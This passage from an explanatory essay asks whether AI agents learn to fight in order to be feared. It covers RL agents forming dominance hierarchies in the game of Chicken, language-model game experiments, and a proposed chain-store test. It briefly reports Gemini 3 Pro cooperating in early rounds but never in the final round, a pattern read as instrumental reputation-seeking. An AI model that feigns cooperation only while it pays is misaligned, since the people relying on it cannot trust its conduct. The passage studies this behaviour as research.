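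### Learning who gives way

Agents that do adapt can learn whom to avoid fighting. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied this with the game of Chicken. They called daring "hawk" and swerving "dove", and used these payoffs:

| A player's choice | If the opponent plays dove | If the opponent plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | 0 | −2 |
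| Hawk | 5 | −10 |

Suppose neither player knows who will give way. If the opponent plays hawk with probability *p*, playing hawk earns 5 − 15*p* on average and playing dove earns −2*p*. These are equal when *p* is 5/13, so in equilibrium each plays hawk about 38% of the time. They clash in 15% of games and together lose 1.5 per game on average. If both know that one always plays hawk and the other always gives way, they never clash and together gain 3 per game. The player who gives way loses 2 instead of about 0.8, but would lose 10 by fighting back.

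Rachum and colleagues trained 300 populations of six agents by reinforcement learning, a method that makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that earned it a reward. They paired the agents at random and showed each one only which agent it was facing. The agents formed dominance hierarchies, in which each usually played hawk against those below it and dove against those above it. Although all the agents learned by the same method, the populations formed 248 different hierarchies, so an agent's rank seems to have depended on chance events early in play. Baboons also used an arbitrary difference to settle who gave way when they left a female to whichever male had arrived first.

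The hierarchies depended on the agents recognizing each other, and became weaker when the researchers scrambled the information about who was playing. The agents could also pass a hierarchy on. In groups of two experienced agents and four untrained ones, the untrained agents typically reproduced 80% of the original rankings among themselves.

Each agent learned from experience which opponents would play hawk, so each opponent in effect had a reputation with that agent. But the agents did not fight to build reputations, because each training episode lasted a single round and training rewarded an action only for what it earned in that round. An aggressive agent stayed aggressive because others had begun to give way to it.

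### Have agents learned to fight in order to be feared?

To show that an AI agent escalates to protect its reputation, researchers would need to find one that accepts a loss now so that later opponents will give way, and that stops doing so when those opponents can't see the fight or when no more are coming. Rachum and colleagues leave this to future work. They suggest giving agents learning methods that account for how their actions change what others learn, which might lead an agent to seek a high rank deliberately. The experiments with language models don't show this either. The warnings about reputation in Payne's experiment applied to observers who did not exist, and Chupilkin's game ended with the first attack.

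Affonso's results come closer. In ten-round cooperation games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. This pattern fits an instrumental motive, in which a good reputation matters only while it is useful. But the model may instead have cooperated to avoid retaliation, and the two motives are hard to tell apart when there is only one opponent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. That looks more like an intrinsic preference, but Affonso notes that the model may just not have reasoned backward from the end. In both cases, the reputation at issue was for cooperating, not for resolve.

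The chain-store game that Tingley and Walter ran with Princeton students would be a better test. Researchers could give AI agents the defender's role, leave out any mention of honor or credibility, and vary whether later challengers see what the defender did. If agents fought the first challenger much more often when later challengers could see it, that would be good evidence that they were fighting to deter the later ones.
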